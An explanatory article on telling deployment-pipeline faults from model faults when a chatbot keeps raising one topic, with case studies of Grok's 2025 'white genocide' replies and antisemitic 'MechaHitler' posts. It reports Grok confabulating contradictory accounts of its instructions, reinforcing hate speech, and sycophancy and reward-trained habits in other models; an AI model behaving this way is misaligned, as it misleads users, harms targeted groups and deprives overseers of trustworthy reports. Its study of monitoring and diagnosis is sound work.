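# When a chatbot keeps raising one topic with many users: telling deployment faults from model faults

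## How a chatbot's answer is assembled, and what counts as topic fixation

Topic fixation is a fault in which a chatbot brings up one subject in its replies to many users, far more often than their requests explain. In a well-known case from May 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot run there by Elon Musk's company xAI, how many times the television company HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then, with no transition, added a paragraph about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) collects other such replies, including one that restated a post by the Pope in terms of the video game Fortnite and then moved on to attacks on white farmers. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) reports that a baseball podcast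 asked for a player's statistics and received them, followed by a passage about white farmers.

These users had no obvious connection with one another, and neither did their questions, but they were all using the same software. A deployed chatbot consists of a trained model, whose behavior depends on a huge set of numbers called weights, and the more ordinary software that the operator builds around it. Either part can bring an unwanted subject into a reply. Finding out which one did requires some knowledge of what happens between the question and the answer.

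### From the question to the reply

Suppose a user asks a typical chatbot of late 2026 the HBO question. The details and order of the steps vary by company, but the layers are much the same.

The first step in answering a request is choosing a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose the model for each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router weighed the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit cues such as "think hard about this". OpenAI later withdrew the router for users on the free and $5 plans, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported. By October 2026 the choice depended largely on the user's plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users. The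 subject of a question can also affect the choice. On most Claude applications, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, questions that trigger the cybersecurity safeguards go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those that trigger the biology safeguards go to Opus 5. Two people can therefore type the same words on the same day and get answers from different models. Each route serves some of the users, and that group can change from one day to the next because companies release new versions in stages, by plan, region or platform.

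Software then fills in a prompt template, a stored text with blanks. The template includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and comes before the user's message in every conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) runs to several thousand words and has one blank, for the current date and time. Everyone who uses the same model in the same version of the product gets the same system prompt, so a careless sentence in it can affect all of them. Prompt writers seem aware of this. Anthropic used the shared system prompt to inform Claude Opus 5 of the suspension of two other models in June 2026. The notice, quoted by Willison (2026), instructs the model to confirm the events "if asked". Without that condition, the model might have brought up export controls with many users who had no interest in them.

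Even a harmless example in a system prompt might make a chatbot more likely to mention the example's subject. The Fable 5.1 prompt illustrates a copyright rule with a request for a birthday banner showing a blue hedgehog, and a model reply that offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, typed in the same request and got the same axolotl. He wondered whether the model would now be slightly more likely to mention axolotls in general. His test can't settle that, because he used the same request as the example. Axolotls in replies to unrelated requests, such as questions about tax returns, would be better evidence.

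The next layer of material varies from person to person. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. This layer belongs to one user and can produce a small fixation of its own. Josh Woodward, the Google executive in charge of the Gemini app, warned of "over-personalization" in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026), which launched a feature that draws on a user's email and photos. In his example, the system sees hundreds of photos of a parent at a golf course and concludes that the parent loves golf, when the parent is there out of love for a son who plays. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a reviewer who switched the feature off found that Gemini stopped bringing up old details from unrelated chats. That is one person's impression, but it is what one would expect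 if the personal layer were the cause.

The operator's software may also add injected text, meaning instructions or content that the user did not write. Anthropic names six kinds of reminder that it may send to Claude when a classifier (a small model that scans the conversation) is triggered or some other condition is met. It adds one of them, for long conversations, to the end of the user's message. Only users who meet the condition receive the reminder, but they all receive the same wording. Retrieval, which fetches documents, posts or search results, also affects only some users. A widely read article can be added to the requests of thousands of people who ask about roughly the same thing.

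The rendered request is the complete text that reaches the model, and it can differ a lot from any template outsiders can read. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which it does not publish. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, though here it fits what the company discloses. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only Anthropic and xAI, out of seven developers, had published system prompts for their own chatbots.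 A published template can therefore reveal a suspicious sentence, but it can't rule out a fault elsewhere in the pipeline.

Caches save the operator from doing the same work twice. A prompt cache stores the processed form of text that many requests begin with. That is probably why the date comes so late in Anthropic's prompt, as Willison notes, since everything before the blank for the date stays identical from one request to the next. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (word pieces) of fresh input to Fable 5.2, and $0.20 per million for input read from the cache. A prompt cache that works properly doesn't change the content of the reply. A semantic cache is riskier, because it reuses a whole earlier answer when software judges a new question similar enough to an old one. One bad answer can then reach everyone who shares the cache.

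The model then generates a reply under settings such as randomness and the amount of reasoning. The operator sets defaults for some of these, and the user picks others. In August 2026 ChatGPT's Plus and Pro users got a slider for how much thought goes into each answer, and Free users got a "Think" button, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Filters run last. They usually apply the same rules to everyone but act on few conversations, and they may block a reply or put something next to it. For example, Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicide risk and brings up a banner with helplines. If such a classifier began to misfire, users would see an unwanted subject that the model had never mentioned.

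This is why it matters that the affected users are unconnected. Personal layers produce personal obsessions, such as golf for one user and train journeys for another. For thousands of strangers to get South Africa from their own memories, each would have to have stored it separately. That is unlikely but possible, since the same newsletter can sit in a million inboxes, but seeing the topic in a new account with no history would rule it out. Otherwise, the cause is very likely something the users share, which could be the system prompt or the model's weights. The weights are often shared more widely than any prompt, so the fact that many people see a fault at once is not evidence against the model as its source.

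It also helps to know which users a fault doesn't affect. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about its quality, but their descriptions hardly matched. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that three unrelated product changes had each affected a different slice of the traffic on a different schedule. The API, through which developers call the model directly, was unaffected. These complaints concerned a decline in quality, not a recurring topic, but the same reasoning about slices of traffic applies to topic fixation.

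### The fixation ratio

"Far more often than their requests explain" needs a number. For a given topic, take the replies to requests that have nothing to do with it, and work out the share that mention the topic anyway. Do the same for an earlier period, the baseline. Then

fixation ratio = share of unrelated replies that mention the topic now ÷ the same share in the baseline period

A ratio near 1 means nothing has changed. In this invented example, the topic is lighthouses, and an engineer samples 100,000 replies from each of three weeks. The first week is ordinary. In the second, a bad line in the system prompt makes the chatbot bring up lighthouses. In the third, the line is gone and the chatbot works correctly, but a storm has knocked down a famous lighthouse and people are asking about it. In all three weeks, every answer to a lighthouse question mentions lighthouses.

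| | Ordinary week | Faulty prompt | Storm in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about lighthouses | 500 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Unrelated requests | 99,500 | 99,500 | 94,000 |
| Unrelated replies that mention lighthouses | 199 | 3,980 | 188 |
| Share of unrelated replies | 0.2% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Fixation ratio | baseline | 20 | 1 |
| All mentions, compared with the ordinary week | baseline | 6.4 times | 8.9 times |

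An engineer who simply counted mentions would have sounded the louder alarm in the storm week, when nothing was wrong.

The Grok case had the same problem. Nolan and Smith note that on Monday of that week President Trump had announced the arrival of a first group of white South Africans in the United States, so mentions of South Africa could have risen even if the chatbot had no fault. The news doesn't explain why they would appear in an answer about HBO. Once the odd replies became known, people, including the two reporters, began asking Grok about the subject on purpose. The count has to exclude those requests because they are related to the topic.

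Reviewers have to decide which requests count as unrelated to the topic, and some cases are unclear. A question about a weekend on the coast, for example, might well deserve a mention of the storm. It is safer to label the request before reading the reply, because a reply that keeps mentioning lighthouses tends to make the question look more nautical than it was. Reviewers also need to check the mentions themselves. When OpenAI searched its models' output for odd creature words, most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

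A slower kind of false alarm arises when people change what they use chatbots for. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that one broad category of conversation grew from 34% of the total in January 2025 to 60% in June. Suppose that replies in this category mention lighthouses 1% of the time and all other replies 0.1% (both rates are invented). The overall rate then rises by a factor of nearly 1.6, from about 0.41% to 0.64%, even though the chatbot treats each kind of request as before.

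The mix of requests can change because individual users change their habits or because newer users differ from earlier ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) followed the same users over time and found that the share of messages it classes as "expressing", as opposed to asking or doing, rose by about 16 percentage points in India and Brazil and by about 10 in Nigeria and Pakistan. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced the overall trends in Bing Copilot use to differences between users who started at different dates, not to individuals changing their habits. Either kind of change will distort a ratio that lumps all unrelated requests together.

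Computing the ratio separately for each kind of request, or asking the chatbot the same fixed set of questions every day, corrects for changes in the mix of requests. OpenAI has measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, both on a fixed set and in live traffic. The GPT-5 system card reports that the score on the fixed set fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In a random sample of live replies, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. A fixed set will miss a fixation that appears only on questions nobody thought to include, so it seems wise to measure live traffic as well.

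Very rare topics need some care as well. If a word goes from one reply in 100,000 to twelve, the ratio is 12, and the whole affair still amounts to twelve replies. With a baseline of zero there is no ratio at all. The plain rate should therefore always stand next to it. Where to set the alarm is a matter of judgment. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, to 2.75 times its earlier rate, and OpenAI writes that this did not look especially alarming at the time. (Its figure covers use of the word in general, so it presumably includes people who wanted goblins. A true fixation ratio would leave them out.)

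### Model failure, pipeline failure and interaction

When the ratio shows that something is wrong, the cause can be the model, the pipeline around it, or both.

A model failure is a fault in the trained weights. It persists when everything around the model is removed or replaced, so one way to look for it is to test the model without its system prompt. Anthropic does this when it tests how Claude handles conversations about suicide, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies.

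A pipeline failure is a fault in the prompts, retrieval, caches, routing or settings. The model may be working as it did before, but on a faulty request. xAI attributed Grok's behavior to a failure of this type, an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, in an explanation that 404 Media reprinted. The model may have contributed too, since the change concerned a single political topic and a different model might have applied it only to questions on that topic, not to questions about baseball. But the fault still counts as a pipeline failure if the behavior stops when the added instruction is removed and the weights stay the same.

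In an interaction, neither part does much harm without the other. Say a company changes its prompt and its model in the same week, and the share of replies on unrelated subjects that mention lighthouses rises from 0.2% to 4%. Engineers test the new prompt with the old model, then the old prompt with the new model, and get 0.3% both times. The prompt team and the model team can each show that their own change is nearly harmless by itself, so only a test of all four combinations exposes the interaction. Engineers get such numbers by replay (sending logged requests again under controlled conditions) and ablation (removing one element to measure its effect).

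Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a fault in the model's weights, which a prompt brought out. The goblins were most common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI took this clustering as a sign that the goblins were not just an internet fashion, which would have spread more evenly. While training the model for that personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt.

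How a fault was fixed often doesn't show what caused it. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in spring 2025, OpenAI rolled back the update and also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. A prompt can suppress a habit that comes from the model's weights, at least for a while. OpenAI did this in Codex, its programming tool, by adding an instruction against mentioning goblins. It later published a command that removes the instruction, so users can restore the behavior.

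## Grok and South Africa, May 2025: an edited system prompt

xAI's explanation for the replies about South Africa was that someone had changed Grok's prompt without permission. The company published it late on Thursday, 15 May 2025, nearly two days after the change. By then reporters had tested the chatbot, researchers had guessed at the cause, and Grok had produced several explanations that contradicted one another. Some of the guesses were good, though nobody outside the company could confirm them.

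### The replies and their deletion

The change took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, 14 May, according to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted. It affected the bot that replies publicly when people tag Grok under a post on X. By the afternoon users had noticed, and Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at The New York Times, was sharing screenshots.

For Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*, a reporter searched X for the word "puppy", found a comedy writer's photo of his dog, and asked Grok, "is this true?" Grok replied that the claim of a white genocide in South Africa was "highly contested", and went on to murder figures and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" ("Boer" here means a white farmer). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, put the same question under a photo she had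 taken at a dog show. She got much the same answer, as Newsday (2025) reported. Another user asked for an analysis of a video in which a piglet shows off her blankets. Futurism's *Like a Broken Grok* quotes the reply, which opens with white genocide. (The genocide claim is unfounded. Police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the usual motive is theft, as Nolan and Smith point out.)

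Some of Grok's replies were normal. The Gizmodo reporter also asked about a famous joke post, in which a man budgets $3,600 for candles, and about an article in Time, and Grok answered both normally. Gizmodo guessed that other people had probably asked about the candles before. Three questions are too few to show how common the fault was, and some of the evidence was soon lost. By 6:45 p.m. Eastern time, twelve and a half hours after the change, the puppy reply and many others had disappeared. Accounts differ on who removed them. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) says Grok deleted its own replies, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) attributes the deletions to X, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says only that "someone" removed them.

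The remaining public evidence was mostly screenshots, which people had taken because the replies were odd. Screenshots can show that the fault existed, but they can't be used to calculate a fixation ratio because hardly anyone takes screenshots of normal replies. xAI presumably had the full logs, but it gave no count in its statement.

### What the pattern suggested

Even so, outsiders could work out a lot before Thursday night. The fault began suddenly. On Tuesday, Elon Musk had shared a post claiming that each white cross in a long row in South Africa stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok to check the claim, and it answered, correctly, that the crosses commemorate farm victims of all races. A day later, it was bringing up the subject in replies to pictures of dogs. The investor Paul Graham wrote that this looked like "buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch".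 That seems right, but a patch can change the model's weights as well as its prompt.

The fault also concerned a single subject. Grok still answered the HBO question correctly before it changed the topic, so its general abilities seemed intact. Personal memories were an unlikely cause, because CNBC's reporters got the replies from several X accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). The examples that circulated were replies on X, and Gizmodo, CNBC and Golbeck all describe tests on X only. A comparison with Grok's separate app that afternoon would have been useful. If the app ran the same weights under a different prompt and behaved normally, the weights would have been a much less likely cause.

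Grok stopped raising the topic within hours. Before xAI issued its statement, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media he suspected that text about white genocide was being placed in front of every user's message. He argued that a subtler change to the model's weights would affect only answers to relevant questions and would take much longer to make.

The argument from relevance is the weaker one, because a change inside the model can also push a subject into unrelated answers. In 2024 Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot in which researchers had amplified the internal features that represent the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who also suspected the system prompt, mentioned this precedent to 404 Media as an alternative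 explanation. He also suggested careless fine-tuning, meaning extra training on a small set of new examples, after which a model may apply the new pattern everywhere.

Guzdial's point about speed is stronger but not conclusive. A company can prepare new weights for weeks, release them overnight, and restore the old ones about as fast as it could restore an old prompt. There was still reason to strongly suspect the prompt, mainly because editing it is the easiest way to get this result and because xAI had already blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change for an episode in February, as Fortune (2025) reported.

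Golbeck noted that chatbot answers normally vary but Grok kept making nearly identical points, and she concluded that someone must have "hard-coded" the response. The recurring points suggest that the replies drew on the same text, but their wording varied, which would not happen with a canned answer. An instruction that the model followed in slightly different words each time fits the evidence better.

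### The prompt that Grok recited

Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, published what looked like that instruction. She had asked Grok about its system prompt, and it gave her a passage it called "verbatim". Landymore quotes the text in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. The passage instructs Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. It also instructs Grok to acknowledge that the issue is complex, but to reflect this perspective in its responses "even if the query is unrelated".

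If the passage is genuine, the model in the HBO case would have received a single text containing both a question about television and a standing instruction about South Africa. It was trained to satisfy both users and operators, and the easiest way to do that is to answer the question and then add a paragraph on the operator's topic. The HBO reply follows this pattern, and its extra paragraph opens with "Regarding". When a user asks "is this true?" under a photo of a puppy, the model has almost nothing to check. The only disputed claim in the whole request is in the system prompt, so the reply may be entirely about that claim.

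The most important part of the instruction is the final clause, which extended it to off-topic questions. Anthropic's notice to Claude about suspended models, by contrast, applied only "if asked". But Grok might have raised the subject in unrelated conversations even without that clause. Riedl warned that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions. One theory that circulated online, described by UnHerd, was that a developer had seen a growing number of questions about white genocide and added a rule to call the subject controversial without dismissing the claim altogether, which the system then applied far too widely.

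This theory fits the replies better than the recited text does in one respect, because the recited text instructs Grok to accept the genocide as real and Grok mostly didn't. In the HBO reply, Grok noted that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and added, "I remain skeptical of both narratives". Perhaps the model followed the part about complexity but not the rest, or perhaps the real instruction called for something closer to what Grok wrote.

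The phrase "even if the query is unrelated" is also a strange thing to ask for, because someone hoping to shift opinion quietly would not want the subject raised in replies to pictures of piglets. But a person inventing a prompt to explain those replies would add just such a phrase, and a language model might add it for the same reason. Tufekci herself pointed out that Grok might have made the text up.

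### Why Grok was a poor witness

Over two days Grok gave at least five accounts of the incident. It told CNBC on Wednesday that it appeared to have been instructed to address the subject, then on Thursday morning that it had not been programmed to promote any such idea. When Nolan and Smith asked, it described an explicit directive from xAI. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025) includes a user's exchange in which Grok attributed the incident to a mixture of deliberate training and a glitch.

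Grok's most technical explanation appears in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025). Grok claimed that a fine-tuning update had given too much weight to the subject's "embeddings" (the lists of numbers that represent words and topics inside a model), and that xAI had fixed the problem by "rebalancing" them. This reads like an engineer's summary, but it contradicts what xAI published soon afterwards. A language model can easily produce technical detail, so such detail should not make its explanation more believable.

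If the rendered request contains a system prompt, the model can copy it out, sometimes accurately. But a model doesn't normally have access to the company's change log or other users' conversations, so it can't reliably report who edited a prompt or why another user got an odd answer. When asked anyway, it tends to produce a plausible explanation. When Grok recited the instruction to Tufekci, it added that the instruction had entered its system on Wednesday. System prompts don't usually record when a sentence was inserted, so Grok probably generated a plausible date or picked it up elsewhere.

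Grok can search X and the news, so it could have picked up the claim that it had been instructed from there. Its Wednesday replies to CNBC cited users' posts and press reports about the strange behavior as evidence that someone had adjusted it. This creates a loop in which users speculate that xAI gave an order, Grok finds the speculation and repeats it, users post the reply as a confession, and later replies can draw on that confession. Several people got similar wording from Grok about accepting white genocide "as real" and the song as "racially motivated". Such agreement would normally be evidence of a shared text in the request, but the wording was already all over X, where Grok was searching. The same words from several new accounts with search turned off would have been stronger evidence.

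The questions were also leading. One of CNBC's questions was whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss white genocide "specifically", which suggested an explanation the model could repeat.

After xAI's statement, Grok's explanation changed again. Its new answer was that "some rogue employee at xAI" had tweaked its prompts. The statement as VentureBeat reprinted it doesn't contain the words "rogue employee", but CNN attributed them to the company.

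### Fraser's "Post Analysis"

Landymore reports that Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, thought Grok had invented the prompt it recited, piecing it together from the available evidence, but had got roughly right what happened. Fraser thought the real instruction to bring up white genocide had been given to a separate AI agent that users never see. This agent would search the web and X and write a "Post Analysis", which software would insert into the request Grok received. In that case, the instruction could be absent from Grok's own system prompt, and asking Grok to recite that prompt would not reveal it.

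In the terms used here, Fraser was proposing a fault in injected text. His account explains why a question about a dog show got the answer "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial", which would make sense if the analysis of the post had already introduced the claim. It might also explain why the candle joke got a normal answer, since an agent that writes a fresh analysis for each post could mention South Africa in some and not in others. But a model that follows a system prompt instruction only some of the time would produce the same unevenness.

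Fraser's evidence was that Grok had referred to the Post Analysis in several replies. A model's statements about its own inputs can be unreliable, but these references are somewhat better evidence than the confessions, because an odd label mentioned in passing is less likely to be an attempt to please the questioner than a full answer to "who told you to say this?" At best, they show that a text with that name existed, not that it contained the instruction.

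The fault lay in the pipeline either way, but a published system prompt would not be enough to test Fraser's theory. That would require the hidden agent's instructions or a log of the complete rendered requests, which only xAI had.

### What xAI confirmed

xAI wrote that an "unauthorized modification" to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It added that the change violated its policies and that someone had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. If this is true, it settles the main question. The cause was a prompt, and neither new weights nor "rebalanced" embeddings come into it. Guzdial and Riedl had pointed to the right layer.

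The company published no test results to support its explanation that an edited system prompt was the cause, such as logged requests replayed with and without the instruction. But the timing fits that explanation, and no outsider seems to have produced good evidence for a change to the weights.

xAI didn't publish the instruction, so its statement neither confirms nor refutes the wording that Tufekci got. "The Grok response bot's prompt" most naturally means the main system prompt, which counts against Fraser, but a company might use the same phrase for the whole set of prompts behind the bot. xAI also didn't explain how someone got such access or why the change at first went unnoticed, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) and The Decoder both report that xAI reversed the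 change, and Grok's replies support this, but the statement doesn't give a time for the reversal.

On 15 May, after the South Africa replies had apparently stopped, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggested that this might be a side effect of the edit. But the prompts that xAI published that Thursday, as Newsday quotes them, included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Ordinary instructions like these could have produced the reply without any tampering. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the exact text of the edited prompt.

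### "Unauthorized", and the promised remedies

Many people doubted that the change was "unauthorized", and xAI did not name who made it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* observed that xAI implied an insider was responsible without saying that an employee made the change, and suspected Musk himself. He had a motive, since he often promotes the genocide claim and Grok had just contradicted a post he shared. Some people saw the time of the change, 3:15 a.m. in California, as a clue, but Musk was traveling in the Middle East, and it was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar. That makes his involvement possible but doesn't show that he was involved. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof, and that staff might have acted on their own to please him. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reports that skeptics asked why xAI had so many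 incidents with rogue employees.

The word is also ambiguous. It could mean that the person had no right to order the change, or only that the change skipped the required review, which someone at any level of seniority could do. None of this affects the diagnosis much, because xAI could be evasive about who edited the prompt and still be right that the prompt was the cause.

One of the three remedies xAI promised was additional checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. This addresses the central problem, because a review process offers little protection if employees can skip it. But xAI didn't say how the checks would prevent them from doing so.

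A team would also monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed. That would have helped on 14 May, when the replies stayed public for hours. Counting how often each subject came up in answers to unrelated questions might have helped even more, and sooner, because a reviewer who reads one reply about South Africa has little reason to be alarmed.

Publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking changes to it, drew more attention than xAI's other remedies. The AI Futures Project called the move "genuinely interesting", and Platformer welcomed it, provided xAI kept it up. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, thought it could be a positive step or "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk.

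A published prompt may not explain every change in a chatbot's behavior. The Decoder noted that in tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Something else might have changed, such as the weights. When someone asked for openness about those other controls too, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

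Publishing a system prompt also helps only if the public copy matches the one in use. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed a prompt containing a sentence that Willison could not find in the history of its published prompts.

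## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025: old instructions restored by a code change

Less than two months after the South Africa replies, Grok praised Hitler on X for much of a day. xAI again blamed text in the rendered request, but this time it said the text was there by accident, because a software update had restored retired instructions. None of the lines that xAI held responsible mentions Hitler or Jews, so the lines alone don't show where the subject came from.

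### Sixteen hours

The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, 7 July 2025, according to the xAI statement reprinted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It was already Tuesday morning in Poland, where users were the first to notice. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video documentary from a careers nonprofit, compares their exchanges with those from Monday, when Grok gave neutral answers about politics even to people who used provocative language. On Tuesday it answered a post about a Polish politician with "Exactly" and an obscenity.

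At about 8 a.m. Pacific time, an account using the name Cindy Steinberg and a stolen photo posted a message celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. A user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot. Maginative (2025) reports that Grok named Steinberg, described the post and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". The phrase is an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, a name from the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D, and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real person.

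xAI disabled Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., a little over sixteen hours after the update. For a time the bot posted only images, and then it stopped doing that too, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

On Wednesday of that week, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Early on Thursday, he wrote that xAI was fixing "a system prompt regression", meaning a fault introduced by an update (Wendling, 2025, *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism*). The apology and the detailed account followed late on Friday. They appeared on Grok's own account, but Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, treated them as a company statement rather than another of the chatbot's guesses about itself.

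In May xAI called the change to the prompt "unauthorized", but in July it blamed an "unintended action". *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) uses "unauthorized changes" for July as well. The difference matters for prevention because stricter permissions can stop a person who skips a review, but not an approved update with an unexpected side effect.

### How code can change a prompt that nobody edits

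xAI located the fault in "an upstream code path", which means software that runs before the model and helps to prepare what it receives. The company didn't publish the code, but it's easy to see how such a thing can happen. Such software often adds blocks of instructions to the rendered request only under certain conditions. When engineers retire a block, they often just stop using it and leave the text where it is.

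Suppose an old block on "casual replies" sits behind a switch, and the switch is off. An engineer then reorganizes the code that reads X posts and renames the switch. The software can't find the setting under its new name, so it falls back on a default, and the default is on. From that moment every request carries the old block, while the file with the main prompt is the same to the last comma. (The example is invented. xAI said only that the update had "appended" deprecated instructions, ones no longer meant for use, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.)

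In May, xAI had promised review checks, but if these covered only the prompt file, they would not have caught a change like this one, because nobody edited that file. The round-the-clock monitoring it had also promised was slow. By its own account, xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, some hours after the Polish users did, and the bot stayed up until mid-afternoon.

The appended text, as xAI published it, also required Grok to mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post. xAI didn't list this line among those it blamed, but it is more likely than the others to make a chatbot keep raising one topic. Such a rule can bring a big enough story into replies to thousands of people who never asked about it. The floods were in the news that week, and Grok mentioned them in its reply to the user who wanted a face identified. The screenshot may have already mentioned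 them, so the reply doesn't prove that the rule had an effect.

### The three lines xAI blamed

To find out which of the old instructions had done the damage, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". Willison (2025) reproduces the result. xAI named three instructions:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the response.
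- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already said.

xAI described most of the effects for all three lines together. They steered Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances for the sake of an engaging reply, which could mean offering unethical or controversial opinions. They also made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech. xAI connected this effect mainly with the instruction about tone, which led Grok to put matching the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. The line about political correctness got no mechanism of its own. It probably removed a reason for holding back.

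This is plausible, because a polite refusal in a thread full of slurs would break an instruction to reflect the thread's tone. But xAI published no rates and didn't say how many requests it had tested, or whether removing one line was enough to stop the posts. So the three lines may have caused the posts only in combination, or each may have been enough alone. In the first case, removing any one line would stop the posts. In the second, removing one would change little, and an engineer who removes the lines one at a time may wrongly clear all of them.

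As xAI described them, the ablations varied the instructions, so they could show that the instructions contributed to the posts but couldn't rule out that the model also contributed.

### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI nevertheless stressed that the update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, went further in an August letter to lawmakers, which Jewish Insider obtained. She called the incident "a bug, plain and simple", confined to the bot's "integration layer on X". It had involved no changes to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, she wrote, and other services that relied on the model were unaffected.

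Outsiders had some evidence that a code change caused the posts. This time people compared the bot on X with Grok's separate app. Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No*, a commentary published the day after the posts, that by all reports the private version of Grok had kept behaving normally. If the bot and the app ran the same weights, the weights can't be the whole explanation. Polish users also got neutral answers on Monday, which fits a change made that night.

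The weights may not have been the same, though. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July, and some people suspected that the bot on X was already running it. One was Wyatt Walls, an experienced tester of language models. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes his evidence, which included a reply about Jeffrey Epstein that Grok wrote as if it were Musk. (Grok 4 was later found to look up Musk's opinions often.) Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, also thought a "soft launch" likely, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. If they were right, the bot and the app differed in their models as well as their prompts, and the app's good behavior is weaker evidence. The passages of Lim's letter that Jewish Insider quotes don't settle this. In them, Lim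 rules out changes to the model as part of the incident, but doesn't explain what Musk meant on 4 July when he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

Something does seem to have changed before Monday night. Mowshowitz collected milder replies from the start of the episode, including one in which Grok called the election of more Democrats "detrimental". A user in that thread remarked that the published prompts hadn't changed. xAI edited those prompts on Sunday evening, so the exchange probably took place before then, more than a day before the faulty update. Replies about the influence of Jewish executives in Hollywood also come before the worst posts in Mowshowitz's account. The old instructions can't explain anything Grok wrote before they returned. Those earlier replies could have come from new weights, an unpublished prompt, or a change in the sources that Grok's searches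 brought up (the reply about Democrats relied on the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank).

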